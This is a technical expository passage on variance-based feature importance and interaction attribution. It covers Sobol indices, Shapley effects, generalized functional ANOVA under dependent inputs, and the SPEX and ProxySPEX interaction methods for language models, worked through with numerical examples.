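For example, let f = x1 + x2 + x1x2, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Given only x1, the expected output is x1, because x2 averages zero. So f₁ = x1, f₂ = x2, and the interaction term is the remainder, x1x2.

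Independence makes the components uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. Here each component has variance 1 and the total is 3. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' used this property to define two measures of importance. A feature's first-order index is the share of the variance that comes from its own component. Its total index also includes every interaction that the feature takes part in. With σ_A² for the variance of a component and σ² for the variance of f,

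$$S_j = \frac{\sigma_{\{j\}}^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad T_j = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{A \ni j} \sigma_A^2.$$

In the example, each feature has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. According to *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016), a feature matters if its first-order index is large and does not if its total index is small. The total index is the share of the variance that remains, on average, once all the other features are known, so it is closely related to permutation importance.

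The two total indices add up to 4/3 because both include the interaction. The Shapley value avoids this double counting. Let the value of a subset be the variance it explains:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\bigr) = \sum_{A \subseteq S} \sigma_A^2.$$

Each component's variance is then like a prize that a team wins only when every member of A is present. By symmetry, the members of A split the prize equally, and by the dummy axiom nobody else gets a share. Additivity allows us to sum over the prizes, so

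$$\phi_j = \sum_{A \ni j} \frac{\sigma_A^2}{|A|}.$$

Each feature in the example gets 1 for its own component plus half of the interaction, for a total of 1.5 out of 3. A Shapley share computed this way always lies between the feature's first-order index and its total index.

The same rule works for a single prediction. At x = (2, 1), the components are 2, 1 and 2, so the attributions are 3 and 2. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) points out that these are the SHAP values when features are independent. A SHAP value then summarizes the decomposition by dividing each interaction equally among its features.

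### What goes wrong under dependence

Functional ANOVA methods still often start by assuming that inputs are independent. For instance, *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) uses the classical decomposition to build fast approximations of computationally intensive simulations. Real inputs are rarely independent, and the classical indices are hard to interpret when inputs depend on each other.

*Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) estimated Sobol indices for the function x1 + x2 + x1x2 with positively correlated features. The first-order indices were 0.64 and 0.65, which add up to 129% of the variance. Including the interaction raised the total to 170%. Because x1 carries information about x2, each feature's index also includes variance that the two share.

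In the linear function from the previous section, f = β1x1 + β2x2 with standardized Gaussian features and correlation ρ, the overlap comes from the correlation. The expected output given x1 is (β1 + β2ρ)x1, which includes part of the second feature's effect. If we still apply the inclusion-exclusion formula, it corrects for the overlap by adding an interaction term, even though the function contains no interaction.

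In the 1990s, Charles Stone proposed a weaker requirement for the components, which Giles Hooker developed in 2007 into what is now called the generalized functional ANOVA. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace this history. The components must still add up to f, but they no longer have to be uncorrelated with all the others. Instead they must satisfy hierarchical orthogonality:

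$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_A(X_A)\,g(X_B)\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every } B \subsetneq A \text{ and every function } g.$$

An interaction between x1 and x2 must therefore be uncorrelated with every function of x1 alone and every function of x2 alone. Any part of the interaction that can be predicted from one feature alone belongs in that feature's component. The components f₁ and f₂, however, may be correlated with each other. For the linear function, the components β1x1 and β2x2 meet the requirement without an interaction term.

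For two features, Chastaing and colleagues estimate the components in alternation. Their procedure averages f given x1, subtracts the result from f, and averages the remainder given x2. It then returns to x1, this time subtracting the new estimate for x2 from f first. Suppose f has coefficients β = (1, −2) and the features have correlation ρ = 0.9. The first estimate of the coefficient on x1 is −0.8, which has the wrong sign because a high x1 usually comes with a high x2, which lowers f. The first estimate for x2 is −0.38. The second round gives −0.46 and −0.69, and the estimates converge to 1 and −2. Each round multiplies the remaining error by ρ², or 0.81. If the features were identical, ρ² would be 1 and the error would never shrink.

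### The no-holes condition

Chastaing and colleagues prove that exactly one such decomposition exists if the data satisfy a condition on their probability density p. There must be a constant M > 0 such that, for every way of splitting the features into two groups,

$$p(x) \ge M\,p(x_A)\,p(x_{\bar A}).$$

The product on the right is the density x would have if the two groups were independent. The condition requires the actual density to be at least a fixed fraction M of that product, so values that are possible for each group separately must also be possible together. For two continuous features, this means that the data are a mixture in which a share M of the examples have independently drawn features.

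Across a dataset, interventional masking draws its inputs from that same product density. If the condition holds, any kind of masked input is at most 1/M times as common as it is in real data. Unless M is tiny, the theorem therefore applies where interventional masking causes the least trouble.

The condition rules out holes, which are combinations of individually possible values that never occur together. A table with columns for gender and pregnancy has a hole at pregnant men. Two binary features that are always equal leave holes at (1,0) and (0,1). Owen and Prieur give the example of points spread evenly over the triangle where x1 ≤ x2, and note that engineers often impose such limits on a design for safety or cost.

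When the decomposition exists, Chastaing and colleagues measure the importance of a component by its covariance with the output, divided by the variance of the output. These indices always add up to 1. For x1 + x2 + x1x2, they estimated 0.42 for x1, 0.41 for x2 and 0.17 for the interaction. They also list "analytical" values of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22, but these are questionable because they take the interaction to be x1x2 minus its mean. When the features are correlated, this interaction is correlated with x1², which is a function of x1 alone, so it does not satisfy hierarchical orthogonality.

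### Owen and Prieur's objections

Owen and Prieur have two objections to measuring importance in this way. The first is that the no-holes condition is too strict, since it fails even for correlated Gaussian features. Every combination of values is possible, but some are too rare to meet the condition. With ρ = 0.9, the density at (1, −1) is about 0.03% of what it would be under independence, and at (2, −2) it is less than a trillionth. The ratio keeps falling toward zero farther out, so no positive M satisfies the condition.

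Their second objection is that importance can be negative. Take f = x1 − 2x2 with ρ = 0.9. The variance of the output is 1 + 4 − 3.6 = 1.4. The two components are x1 and −2x2, and their covariances with the output are

$$\mathrm{cov}(x_1, f) = 1 - 1.8 = -0.8, \qquad \mathrm{cov}(-2x_2, f) = 4 - 1.8 = 2.2.$$

A feature that f ignores would get zero and so rank above x1, which f does use.

The negative share means that the term x1 partly cancels −2x2. Without x1, the variance would rise from 1.4 to 4, which an engineer trying to reduce the variation in the output might want to know. But the share is an odd measure of importance, because a feature that strongly affects the output can get a score that is near zero or negative.

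Owen and Prieur instead skip the decomposition and compute Shapley values directly from the explained variance, v(S) = var(E[f | X_S]). These values, called Shapley effects, exist for any function with finite variance, even if some combinations of feature values never occur. They are never negative, because knowing another feature's value cannot reduce the explained variance.

For f = x1 − 2x2, the expected output is −0.8x1 given x1 and −1.1x2 given x2. The features therefore explain 0.64 and 1.21 of the variance separately, and 1.4 together. The Shapley effects are

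$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[0.64 + (1.4 - 1.21)\bigr] = 0.415, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[1.21 + (1.4 - 0.64)\bigr] = 0.985.$$

The covariance shares are also Shapley values, but of a different value function. Owen and Prieur mention that if the value of a group is the variance of the sum of its own terms, then each term's Shapley value is its covariance with the total. In this example, the groups {1}, {2} and {1, 2} have values 1, 4 and 1.4, so the first feature's Shapley value is ½[1 + (1.4 − 4)] = −0.8.

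For a linear function, the sum of a group's own terms equals the interventional value function up to a constant. The covariance shares therefore divide the variance of the interventional value function, while Owen and Prieur's Shapley effects divide the variance of the conditional one. Both satisfy the Shapley axioms, so we can't use the axioms to decide which is better.

### The price of Shapley effects

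Like conditional attributions, Shapley effects can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. If f = x1, the second feature explains ρ² of the variance because it predicts the first. Its Shapley effect is ½[ρ² + (1 − 1)] = ρ²/2, and x1 gets the remaining 1 − ρ²/2. With ρ = 0.9, the unused feature gets 0.405.

Owen and Prieur accept this result, even in the extreme case f = 10⁶x1 + x2, where x1 is always 10⁶ times x2. The Shapley effects are equal even though x1 has a much larger coefficient and variance. They find this reasonable because f can be written as a function of either feature alone. This argument is good when the features are interchangeable in every possible example, but it is weaker at ρ = 0.9, where the features often differ and we can observe which one f depends on.

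The problem also affects studies of rare failures. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) uses the model x1 + 6x2 + 4x3 and counts any output above 16 as a failure. A fourth feature does not appear in the formula but is correlated with x2. Its share of the variance in whether a failure occurs grew as the correlation approached 1 or −1. An engineer who relied on that share might spend money controlling a feature that has no effect on the system.

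*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) notes another limitation, which is that a feature's Shapley effect combines its interactions in f and its correlations with other features in a single score. In *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) list the inability to separate the two as a limitation, along with the credit given to unused features. They still build on Shapley effects because the scores are positive, add up to one, and are easy to read as percentages.

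### Proportional marginal effects

In *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) use the term "Shapley's joke" for the credit that Shapley values give to features the model doesn't use, and propose a rule that removes it. With two features, the Shapley value gives each one its separate value plus half of the extra value they contribute jointly. The new rule instead divides that extra value in proportion to their separate values.

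The rule also measures a feature by what would be lost without it. The loss for feature j is the variance that remains when all the other features are known:

$$w_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{var}(f(X) \mid X_{\bar j})\bigr].$$

With two features, the proportional marginal effect of the first is then σ² · w₁/(w₁ + w₂). If f = x1 and ρ = 0.9, the loss is 0.19 for the first feature and 0 for the second, so the first gets all the variance. If f = x1 − 2x2, the losses are 0.19 and 0.76, so the variance of 1.4 is divided between the features in the ratio 1 to 4.

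The table compares the three measures at ρ = 0.9, in units of variance.

| Measure | f = x1: first feature | f = x1: second feature | f = x1 − 2x2: first feature | f = x1 − 2x2: second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance share | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 2.2 |
| Shapley effect | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.415 | 0.985 |
| Proportional marginal effect | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.12 |

Herin and colleagues prove that their measure gives unused features exactly zero, for any number of features, provided that no feature is a function of the others. Their measure is also never negative, and neither of the other two measures has both properties.

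The shares can become unreliable when two features are nearly identical. For f = x1, the share of x2 is 0 unless the features are perfectly correlated. If they are identical, both losses are zero, and the extended definition that Herin and colleagues give for such cases splits the variance evenly. The share of x2 therefore jumps from 0 at a correlation of 0.999 to one half at a correlation of 1. At 0.999, only 0.2% of the variance of x1 is left once x2 is known, and the scores depend entirely on how f behaves within that remaining variation. A small error in estimating the losses could therefore change the scores completely.

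Herin and colleagues recommend reporting both Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects. In their example, f = x1 + x2 and a third feature has correlation ρ with x1. The third feature's Shapley effect is ρ²/4 of the variance, while its proportional marginal effect is 0. From the two scores together, an analyst can tell that the feature carries information about the output but that f does not use it, without knowing the formula for f.

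### Weaker conditions for a unique decomposition

Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) later answered part of Owen and Prieur's first objection. In *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, they prove that a unique decomposition exists under two conditions, neither of which is stated in terms of holes. The first is that no group of features completely determines a feature outside the group. The second limits how strongly groups of features can depend on each other.

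The second condition uses the largest correlation between any function of one feature group and any function of another, after removing what the groups have in common. The negatives of these correlations, one for each pair of groups, form a matrix with ones on the diagonal. The condition requires this matrix to be positive definite, which means that all its eigenvalues are positive. For two Gaussian features, the largest correlation is |ρ|, so the condition holds whenever the features are not perfectly correlated. The theorem therefore covers f = x1 − 2x2, which the no-holes condition excluded.

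The second condition can fail for ordinary data with as few as three features, although Il Idrissi and colleagues describe their conditions as reasonable. For example, it fails for three Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. In the part of the matrix for the single features, each row contains 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which sum to zero, so the matrix is not positive definite. The decomposition may still exist and be unique, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

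The proof also shows geometrically why conditional expectations give the wrong components. Functions can be treated as vectors, with uncorrelated functions at right angles. Taking the expectation of f given x1 then projects f perpendicularly onto the functions of x1. If x1 and x2 are correlated, this projection also picks up part of the effect of x2, which is why x1 − 2x2 produced a coefficient of −0.8 on x1. Recovering the correct coefficient of 1 requires an oblique projection, which is parallel to the other components. Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that the inclusion-exclusion formula with conditional expectations gives the right components for every function only if the features are independent.

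They also suggest dealing with negative importance by reporting a component's own variance separately from its covariances with other components. For x1 − 2x2, the first feature's component has a variance of 1 and a covariance of −1.8, and the second's has a variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.8. These add up to the same shares as before, −0.8 and 2.2, but now it is clear that the negative sign comes from the dependence between the features.

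A decomposition is unique only relative to the rule that defines it. Il Idrissi and colleagues say that hierarchical orthogonality follows from a choice they made in the construction, and that other choices would lead to other decompositions. The theorem cannot show that their decomposition is the right way to assign credit.

### Explicit formulas

Proving that a decomposition exists does not provide a practical way to compute it. For features with finitely many values, a recent series of papers gives explicit formulas, starting with two-valued features. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, construct one building block for each subset of features. For a pair of binary features, the block for the interaction is, up to a constant factor,

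$$\psi_{12}(x_1, x_2) = \frac{(-1)^{x_1 + x_2}}{p(x_1, x_2)}.$$

The block is positive when the features are equal and negative when they differ, and its magnitude is larger where examples are rarer. To average over x2 with x1 fixed, we weight each value by its probability, which cancels the denominator and leaves +1 and −1. These sum to zero for every x1, so the block is uncorrelated with every function of x1, and the same holds for x2. Dividing by the probability therefore produces hierarchical orthogonality under any dependence, as long as all four combinations occur.

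*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* extends the formula to features with any finite number of categories. The components solve a system of linear equations, and the solution is unique exactly when every combination of categories has positive probability. Ferrere and colleagues computed the full decomposition and every Shapley value for two small datasets with all combinations present, taking 0.5 seconds for one and 54 seconds for the other. The results agreed closely with Kernel SHAP, as expected when features are independent.

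*Generalized Functional ANOVA* does the same for continuous features that lie in a box and have a density between two positive constants. Each block is a product of standard polynomials divided by the density of the features involved. The blocks form a Riesz basis, so every function with finite variance has exactly one set of coefficients, and a small change in the function can cause only a proportionally small change in the coefficients.

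Ferrere and colleagues tested a simple version on six tabular datasets, using only single-feature effects and, where needed, interactions between pairs. It reproduced at least 85% of the variance in the models' predictions. Simple components can therefore describe these models well, but a good fit does not show that the estimated components are correct. The researchers say that a statistical analysis of the estimator is still missing, including how errors in the estimated density affect the result.

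These theorems show that if all combinations of values are possible and none is too rare, hierarchical orthogonality determines exactly one decomposition, and there is a formula for it. Dividing each component equally among its features gives a third kind of attribution. It combines an advantage of interventional attributions, which give zero to any feature that f does not use, with an advantage of conditional ones, which use f's outputs only at inputs that can occur.

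### Data with holes

When some combinations of feature values never occur, hierarchical orthogonality does not in general determine a unique decomposition. Ferrere and colleagues illustrate this with two binary features that are always equal. Only two inputs are possible, so a constant and one effect are enough to describe any function. The analyst can assign that effect to either feature or split it between them in any proportion. All of these choices give the same predictions and satisfy hierarchical orthogonality, which does not restrict how the two features' effects, f₁ and f₂, are related.

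Some missing combinations do less harm. In the table with gender and pregnancy, three of the four combinations occur, and neither feature determines the other. The conditions of Il Idrissi and colleagues hold, so there is a unique decomposition, with a constant, an effect of gender, an effect of pregnancy and an interaction of zero. The explicit formula fails here because the plus and minus signs no longer cancel when a combination is missing. Ferrere and colleagues choose the version without an interaction because it is the simplest, but strict hierarchical orthogonality would require that version anyway. The zero interaction does not show how the model would combine the two features, because the decomposition would be the same whatever the model's output for pregnant men.

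With many features, harmful holes are hard to avoid. In a table of limited size, a few columns often identify a row and so determine all the other columns. One of Ferrere and colleagues' datasets describes mushrooms by 22 categorical features, which allow about 10¹⁴ combinations, but only 8,124 occur in the data. Single-feature effects alone reproduced the model's predictions almost perfectly, and odor was among the most important features, as it was under a conditional version of SHAP. But with so few combinations present, many other decompositions could fit equally well.

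To choose among them, Ferrere and colleagues go through the building blocks in a fixed order, starting with single features, and keep each block that adds something new. The order can matter a lot. In one of their tests, the model is the sign of x1 − x2 + 0.5x3, and x3 always equals x2. The procedure assigned nothing to x3, even though the formula uses it, because x2 came earlier in the list and had already accounted for it. If x3 had been listed before x2, x3 would have received the credit and x2 none.

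The 2025 paper on binary features instead penalizes complicated solutions, which also selects one answer. Ferrere and colleagues call this a heuristic and acknowledge that nobody has found a canonical decomposition for data with holes. In the paper on categorical features, they attribute the ambiguity to the data rather than to their method, and expect other additive decompositions of sparse categorical data to have the same problem.

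Adding a few examples of the missing feature combinations makes the decomposition unique again, but adds little evidence. Suppose the two binary features that were always equal now differ in 0.2% of examples, half of them at (1,0) and half at (0,1). Every combination occurs, so the decomposition is unique. It assigns the whole effect to the first feature if the model is "x1" and to the second if the model is "x2". But the two models give the same output on 99.8% of examples, and training on such data does little to make a model accurate on the other 0.2%.

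## How masking creates and hides interactions

An interaction score measures how far the joint effect of several features differs from the sum of their separate effects. For two features, it combines four values of the value function:

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

For the made-up review "not bad", the model returned a rating of 70 for the full text, 40 for "not" alone, 10 for "bad" alone and 50 with both words masked. Alone, "not" lowers the rating by 10 points and "bad" lowers it by 40. Together they raise it by 20, which is 70 points more than the sum of their separate effects. This difference is the interaction score. The Shapley value adds half of it to each word's separate effect, so "not" gets −10 + 35 = 25 and "bad" gets −40 + 35 = −5.

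Many tasks depend on such joint effects. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) gives the example of answering questions about a paragraph, where a good model must match words in the question with words in the text. But interaction scores, like attributions, rely on masked inputs, and errors on those inputs affect interaction scores more than attributions. If the features depend on each other, a score can also indicate an interaction in a model that has none, or fail to show one that exists.

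### From pairs to larger groups

For a group of features S, the general score is

$$m(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

This is the inclusion-exclusion formula from Hoeffding's decomposition. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) shows that each value function has its own functional ANOVA, and that m(S) is the component for S at the input being explained. The choice between a fixed baseline, interventional draws and conditional draws therefore affects which interactions the method finds.

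With three or more features, the interaction between two of them can depend on which others are visible. For example, if f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros, the interaction score for x1 and x2 is 1 when x3 is hidden and 2 when it is visible.

Shapley-type indices summarize these values. The Shapley interaction index averages the pair's score over all sets of other visible features, giving each set size the same total weight, so it returns 1.5 here. The Shapley-Taylor index for pairs divides the three-way interaction equally among the three pairs and returns 1.33. Both indices average the same outputs, so neither corrects a wrong output.

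### Why masking errors affect interactions more

An interaction score for k features compares 2^k outputs, as Fumagalli and colleagues note. If these are all the model's features and the replacement is a fixed baseline, one of the 2^k inputs is the original, one is the baseline, and the rest are hybrids of the two. A pair of features has two hybrids, and a group of five has 30. If the features are dependent, some hybrids may fall where there are no data, like the pregnant men in the medical table.

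The interaction score also gives each output its full weight. Suppose a model has five features and each of the 32 outputs contains an independent random error of the same typical size. The typical error is then about 5.7 times that size in the five-way interaction but only about 0.46 times in a Shapley value, so the interaction is about twelve times as noisy.

Systematic errors can be worse because they may cancel in an attribution but add up in an interaction. With two features, the Shapley value of the first includes half of v({1}) minus half of v({2}). If missingness bias lowers both outputs by 10 points, neither attribution changes. The interaction score subtracts both outputs, so it rises by 20, which can create an interaction.

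The output for a fully masked input is especially influential because it enters the score m(S) of every pair of words. Fumagalli and colleagues analyzed a sentiment model's response to "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". On a scale from −1 to 1, the sentence scored 0.81 and its fully masked version 0.54. They suggest the model is biased toward positive reviews, but 0.54 may only be its output for a string of masks. If this output were a neutral 0 and the other outputs stayed the same, m(S) would fall by 0.54 for every pair.

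A Shapley-type index, which depends less on this one output, gave strong positive interactions to "bad" with "but" and to "but" with "enjoyable". This makes sense because "but" signals that the criticism is about to be reversed.

### The four models again

In the earlier example, two binary features are always equal, and the models "x1", "x2", "x1 AND x2" and "x1 OR x2" agree on every real input. At the input (1,1), the interventional interaction score is

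$$I_{12}^{\text{int}} = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\bigl[f(1,0) + f(0,1)\bigr].$$

The conditional score is 1 − 1 − 1 + ½ = −½ for every model, because either feature alone reveals the other.

| Model | Interventional interaction | Conditional interaction |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x1 AND x2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| x1 OR x2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The interventional scores match the formulas. They are zero for the two models that use a single feature, and they distinguish AND from OR, which the interventional attributions could not. But like those attributions, they depend on the untested outputs at (1,0) and (0,1). The fifth model, which returned 10 and 0 there, would get an interaction score of −4.5.

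The conditional score is −0.5 for all four models, including the one that returns x1 and so cannot contain an interaction. This score reflects redundancy in the data, because once one feature is known, the other adds nothing.

Hierarchical orthogonality gives a third answer, an interaction of zero for all four models. It requires an interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of a single feature. On real inputs, any function of both features is also a function of one, so nothing is left for the interaction. Zero is right for "x1" and "x2", but it hides that the other two models combine their inputs.

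### Redundancy that looks like an interaction

The same thing happens with continuous features, even if every combination of values is possible. For the linear function f = β1x1 + β2x2, where the features are standardized Gaussians with correlation ρ, Owen and Prieur calculate the interaction term that the conditional formula adds to correct for overlapping components:

$$f_{12} = -\beta_2\rho\,x_1 - \beta_1\rho\,x_2.$$

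The hierarchically orthogonal decomposition has no such term. Fumagalli and colleagues also find none with a fixed baseline or with interventional draws.

If β = (1, 0) and ρ = 0.9, the model returns x1 and the reported interaction is −0.9x2, which depends only on the feature the model ignores. An analyst might interpret the score of −0.9 at the input (1, 1) as redundancy, and the score of +0.9 at (1, −1) as two features reinforcing each other. The sign of a conditional interaction therefore does not show whether the effect comes from the model or from the data.

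Correlation also distorts the scores of models that do have an interaction. For f = x1x2 at the input (1, 1), the score would be 1 if the features were independent. With ρ = 0.9, the conditional score is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.9 = 0.1, so the interaction almost disappears from the score. The interventional score is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0.9 = 1.9. The final 0.9 is the average product of the two features, which the method samples jointly when both are hidden.

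### Separating interaction from dependence

*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) shows that the two effects can cancel exactly. The paper defines the value of a set of features as how much of the variance of an outcome Y the set explains. In the first case, Y = x1 + x2 and the features are independent. In the second, Y = x1 + x2 + √6·x1x2 and the features have a correlation of 0.5.

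In both cases, each feature explains 50% of the variance alone and the two explain 100% together. The interaction score is therefore zero in both, although the second case contains a strong interaction and substantial redundancy. All the values of v are the same in both cases, so no other score computed from them could distinguish the two.

Their solution is to fit an additive model, g1(x1) + g2(x2), as closely as possible to the outcome. The best possible prediction from both features, minus this additive model, is what they call the pure interaction, h. It satisfies hierarchical orthogonality. The score then splits into two parts:

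$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) = \mathrm{var}(h) - \mathrm{Dep}.$$

The term Dep collects the effects of dependence between the features and is zero if they are independent. In the second case, the total variance is 10.5 and both terms on the right equal 2.7, so about a quarter of the variance comes from an interaction that the original score misses completely.

This method needs only regressions on real examples, so it avoids off-distribution inputs. For more than two features, it splits them into two groups and measures the interaction between the groups. König and colleagues designed it to study relationships in data, so they deliberately avoid interventional draws. But their definition of a pure interaction works for any function, so an analyst could also apply it to a model's predictions.

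A model can have a small pure interaction without treating its inputs separately. For f = x1x2 with ρ = 0.9, an additive model made of the squares of the two features reproduces about 99% of the variance. The pure interaction is the remaining 1%, even though f only multiplies its inputs. "Almost additive" is a good description of how the model behaves on data like these, but it would no longer hold if the features became less correlated.

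Both effects can occur together, as in models of house prices. Fumagalli and colleagues computed a global interaction score for a boosted-tree model of California housing, using the variance of the interventional value function. Latitude and longitude had a negative interaction, which they interpreted as redundancy. An additive model could also get a negative score, because for f = β1x1 + β2x2 the score equals 2β1β2ρ. In another house-price example, König and colleagues found that longitude and latitude were of limited use separately but highly predictive together, because the pair gives the exact location. The two findings are compatible, because two features can share information and also interact.

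Some researchers instead score reinforcement and redundancy separately. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, study models that classify text-image pairs. They estimate the Shapley interaction index between one word and one image patch, setting hidden features to zero. They point out that a score of zero or less doesn't show whether the features are redundant or work against each other.

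The additional redundancy score is high if showing both features raises the output about as much as showing the better one alone. This happens when the features are redundant, but also when only one of them affects the output. In the four-model example with a baseline of (0,0), the models "x1" and "x1 OR x2" both get a redundancy score of 1, although x2 has no effect on the output of "x1".

Kim and colleagues found that hiding high-scoring pairs reduced performance more than hiding random pairs. Hiding a pair with one important feature would have the same effect, so this result does not confirm that the pairs are redundant.

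### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Interactions are much harder to search for in language models because a text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs of words and more than 75 million groups of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) finds the important groups without checking each one, for inputs with up to about 1,000 features. In its opening example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words treat "never" and "fails" as positive and miss the double negative.

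SPEX represents the model's output as a function of the mask. Let m_i be 1 if feature i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The Fourier expansion of the output is

$$f(m) = \sum_{A \subseteq D} F_A\,(-1)^{\sum_{i \in A} m_i},$$

with one coefficient F_A for each group A. For "not bad", the coefficients are 42.5 for the constant, −12.5 for "not", 2.5 for "bad" and 17.5 for the pair. The coefficient for the pair is a quarter of its interaction score of 70. With more features, it is a quarter of the score averaged over all possible sets of other visible words.

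SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large. Its masks are designed to sum the unknown coefficients into a limited number of totals, 256 in the main experiments. If the assumption holds, many totals contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then flips chosen entries of the masks, which reverses the sign of some coefficients. The pattern of signs identifies the group of features that a coefficient belongs to, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal. After finding a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from the totals and repeats the search.

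Kang and colleagues prefer the Fourier expansion to the scores m(S) because its terms are uncorrelated over random masks. Small errors in the model's outputs therefore cause only small errors in the Fourier coefficients, whereas the inclusion-exclusion formula for m(S) can amplify them.

The design hides each feature with probability one half. The paper introduces the method with a mask token, but in the text experiments the researchers replaced hidden words or sentences with a token for unknown words. For images, they blurred the hidden patches. The output was a sentiment score for movie reviews and, for question answering, a measure of how likely the model was to repeat the answer it gave to the full text.

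They tested the fit by comparing its predictions with the model's outputs on 10,000 new random masks for each input. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means the fit does no better than always predicting the average. The table gives results for reviews and two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP.

| Data | Features | SPEX | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
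| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |

Interactions clearly help to predict the outputs on these masks. The negative results for Kernel SHAP are less informative, because its regression gives the most weight to masks that hide almost everything or almost nothing, while the test uses masks that hide about half of the input. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the full input, not to predict other masked outputs.

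SPEX needs many model runs. Its main setting used 31,488 masks for a text with 93 to 215 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gets equally accurate fits with about a tenth as many masks. It draws masks uniformly at random, records the language model's outputs, and trains boosted decision trees to predict them. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients, which requires no further runs of the language model. Keeping about 200 of them was enough to preserve the accuracy of the fit.

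The trees work well because when a group of features has a large coefficient, the smaller groups within it tend to have large coefficients too. Butler and colleagues took the groups with the largest coefficients for 20 inputs in each of two tasks and removed one feature at a time from each group. More than 80% of the resulting groups also had large coefficients. They interpret this as a hierarchy in how the models use features, but some of the pattern may come from the Fourier expansion itself. A model that responds only if three particular words are all visible has equally large coefficients for all eight subsets of those words, although it contains a single three-way interaction.

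Some evidence for these methods does not depend on agreement over random masks. In HotpotQA, people had marked the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX recovered these sentences better than the other interaction methods, and in one text of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. This suggests that the method finds relevant sentences, although the model may not have used the same sentences a reader needs.

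Kang and colleagues also studied an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley" that pushed the model toward the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the model had overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle. This is plausible, but they did not test it on intact text.

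Such a test was done on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. Many words in the problem's last sentence, which warns that pulling the lever may strain an unstretched body, had negative scores. The warning should make the correct answer more likely, but deleting the whole sentence raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. Because the shortened problem is still ordinary English, this is stronger evidence than the scores alone that the sentence misled the model.

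### Decompositions over masks and over inputs

Ferrere and colleagues show that the Fourier expansion is identical to the functional ANOVA if the features are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but they warn that real data rarely meet this condition. SPEX meets it because its variables are the entries of the mask, which the analyst draws at random. Its decomposition is therefore unique, and the variances of its components add up to the total variance, no matter how strongly the words depend on each other in real text.

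However, these are variances over masked copies of a single input. In "not bad", the interaction accounts for 65% of the variance over the four masks, but this figure does not measure how much interactions contribute to the differences between ratings of real reviews.

For tabular data, an analyst can compute both kinds of decomposition, and they may disagree. In the four-model example, random masks applied to (1,1) with a baseline of (0,0) produce all four combinations equally often. The interaction score is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the other two models. Over real inputs, the hierarchically orthogonal interaction is 0 for all four models. For text, a decomposition over real inputs is hard even to define by position, because the fifth word of one review has no particular relation to the fifth word of another.

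Randomly masked inputs also rarely resemble the original. If each of 100 features has a 50% chance of staying visible, about 95% of masks keep between 40 and 60 features. The chance of keeping 90 or more is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Among 10,000 masks, we would expect fewer than one to keep even 70.

An explanation can fit a model's outputs on random masks very well and still be wrong about the original text. Suppose a model's output is a sum of word effects, plus 10 points if at least 90 of the 100 words are visible, because only then is the text coherent. Random masks would almost never leave that many words visible, so a method that recovered the sum exactly would get an R² of 1 on any realistic number of them. Its prediction for the unmasked text would still be 10 points too low, because it would miss what the model does only with coherent text.

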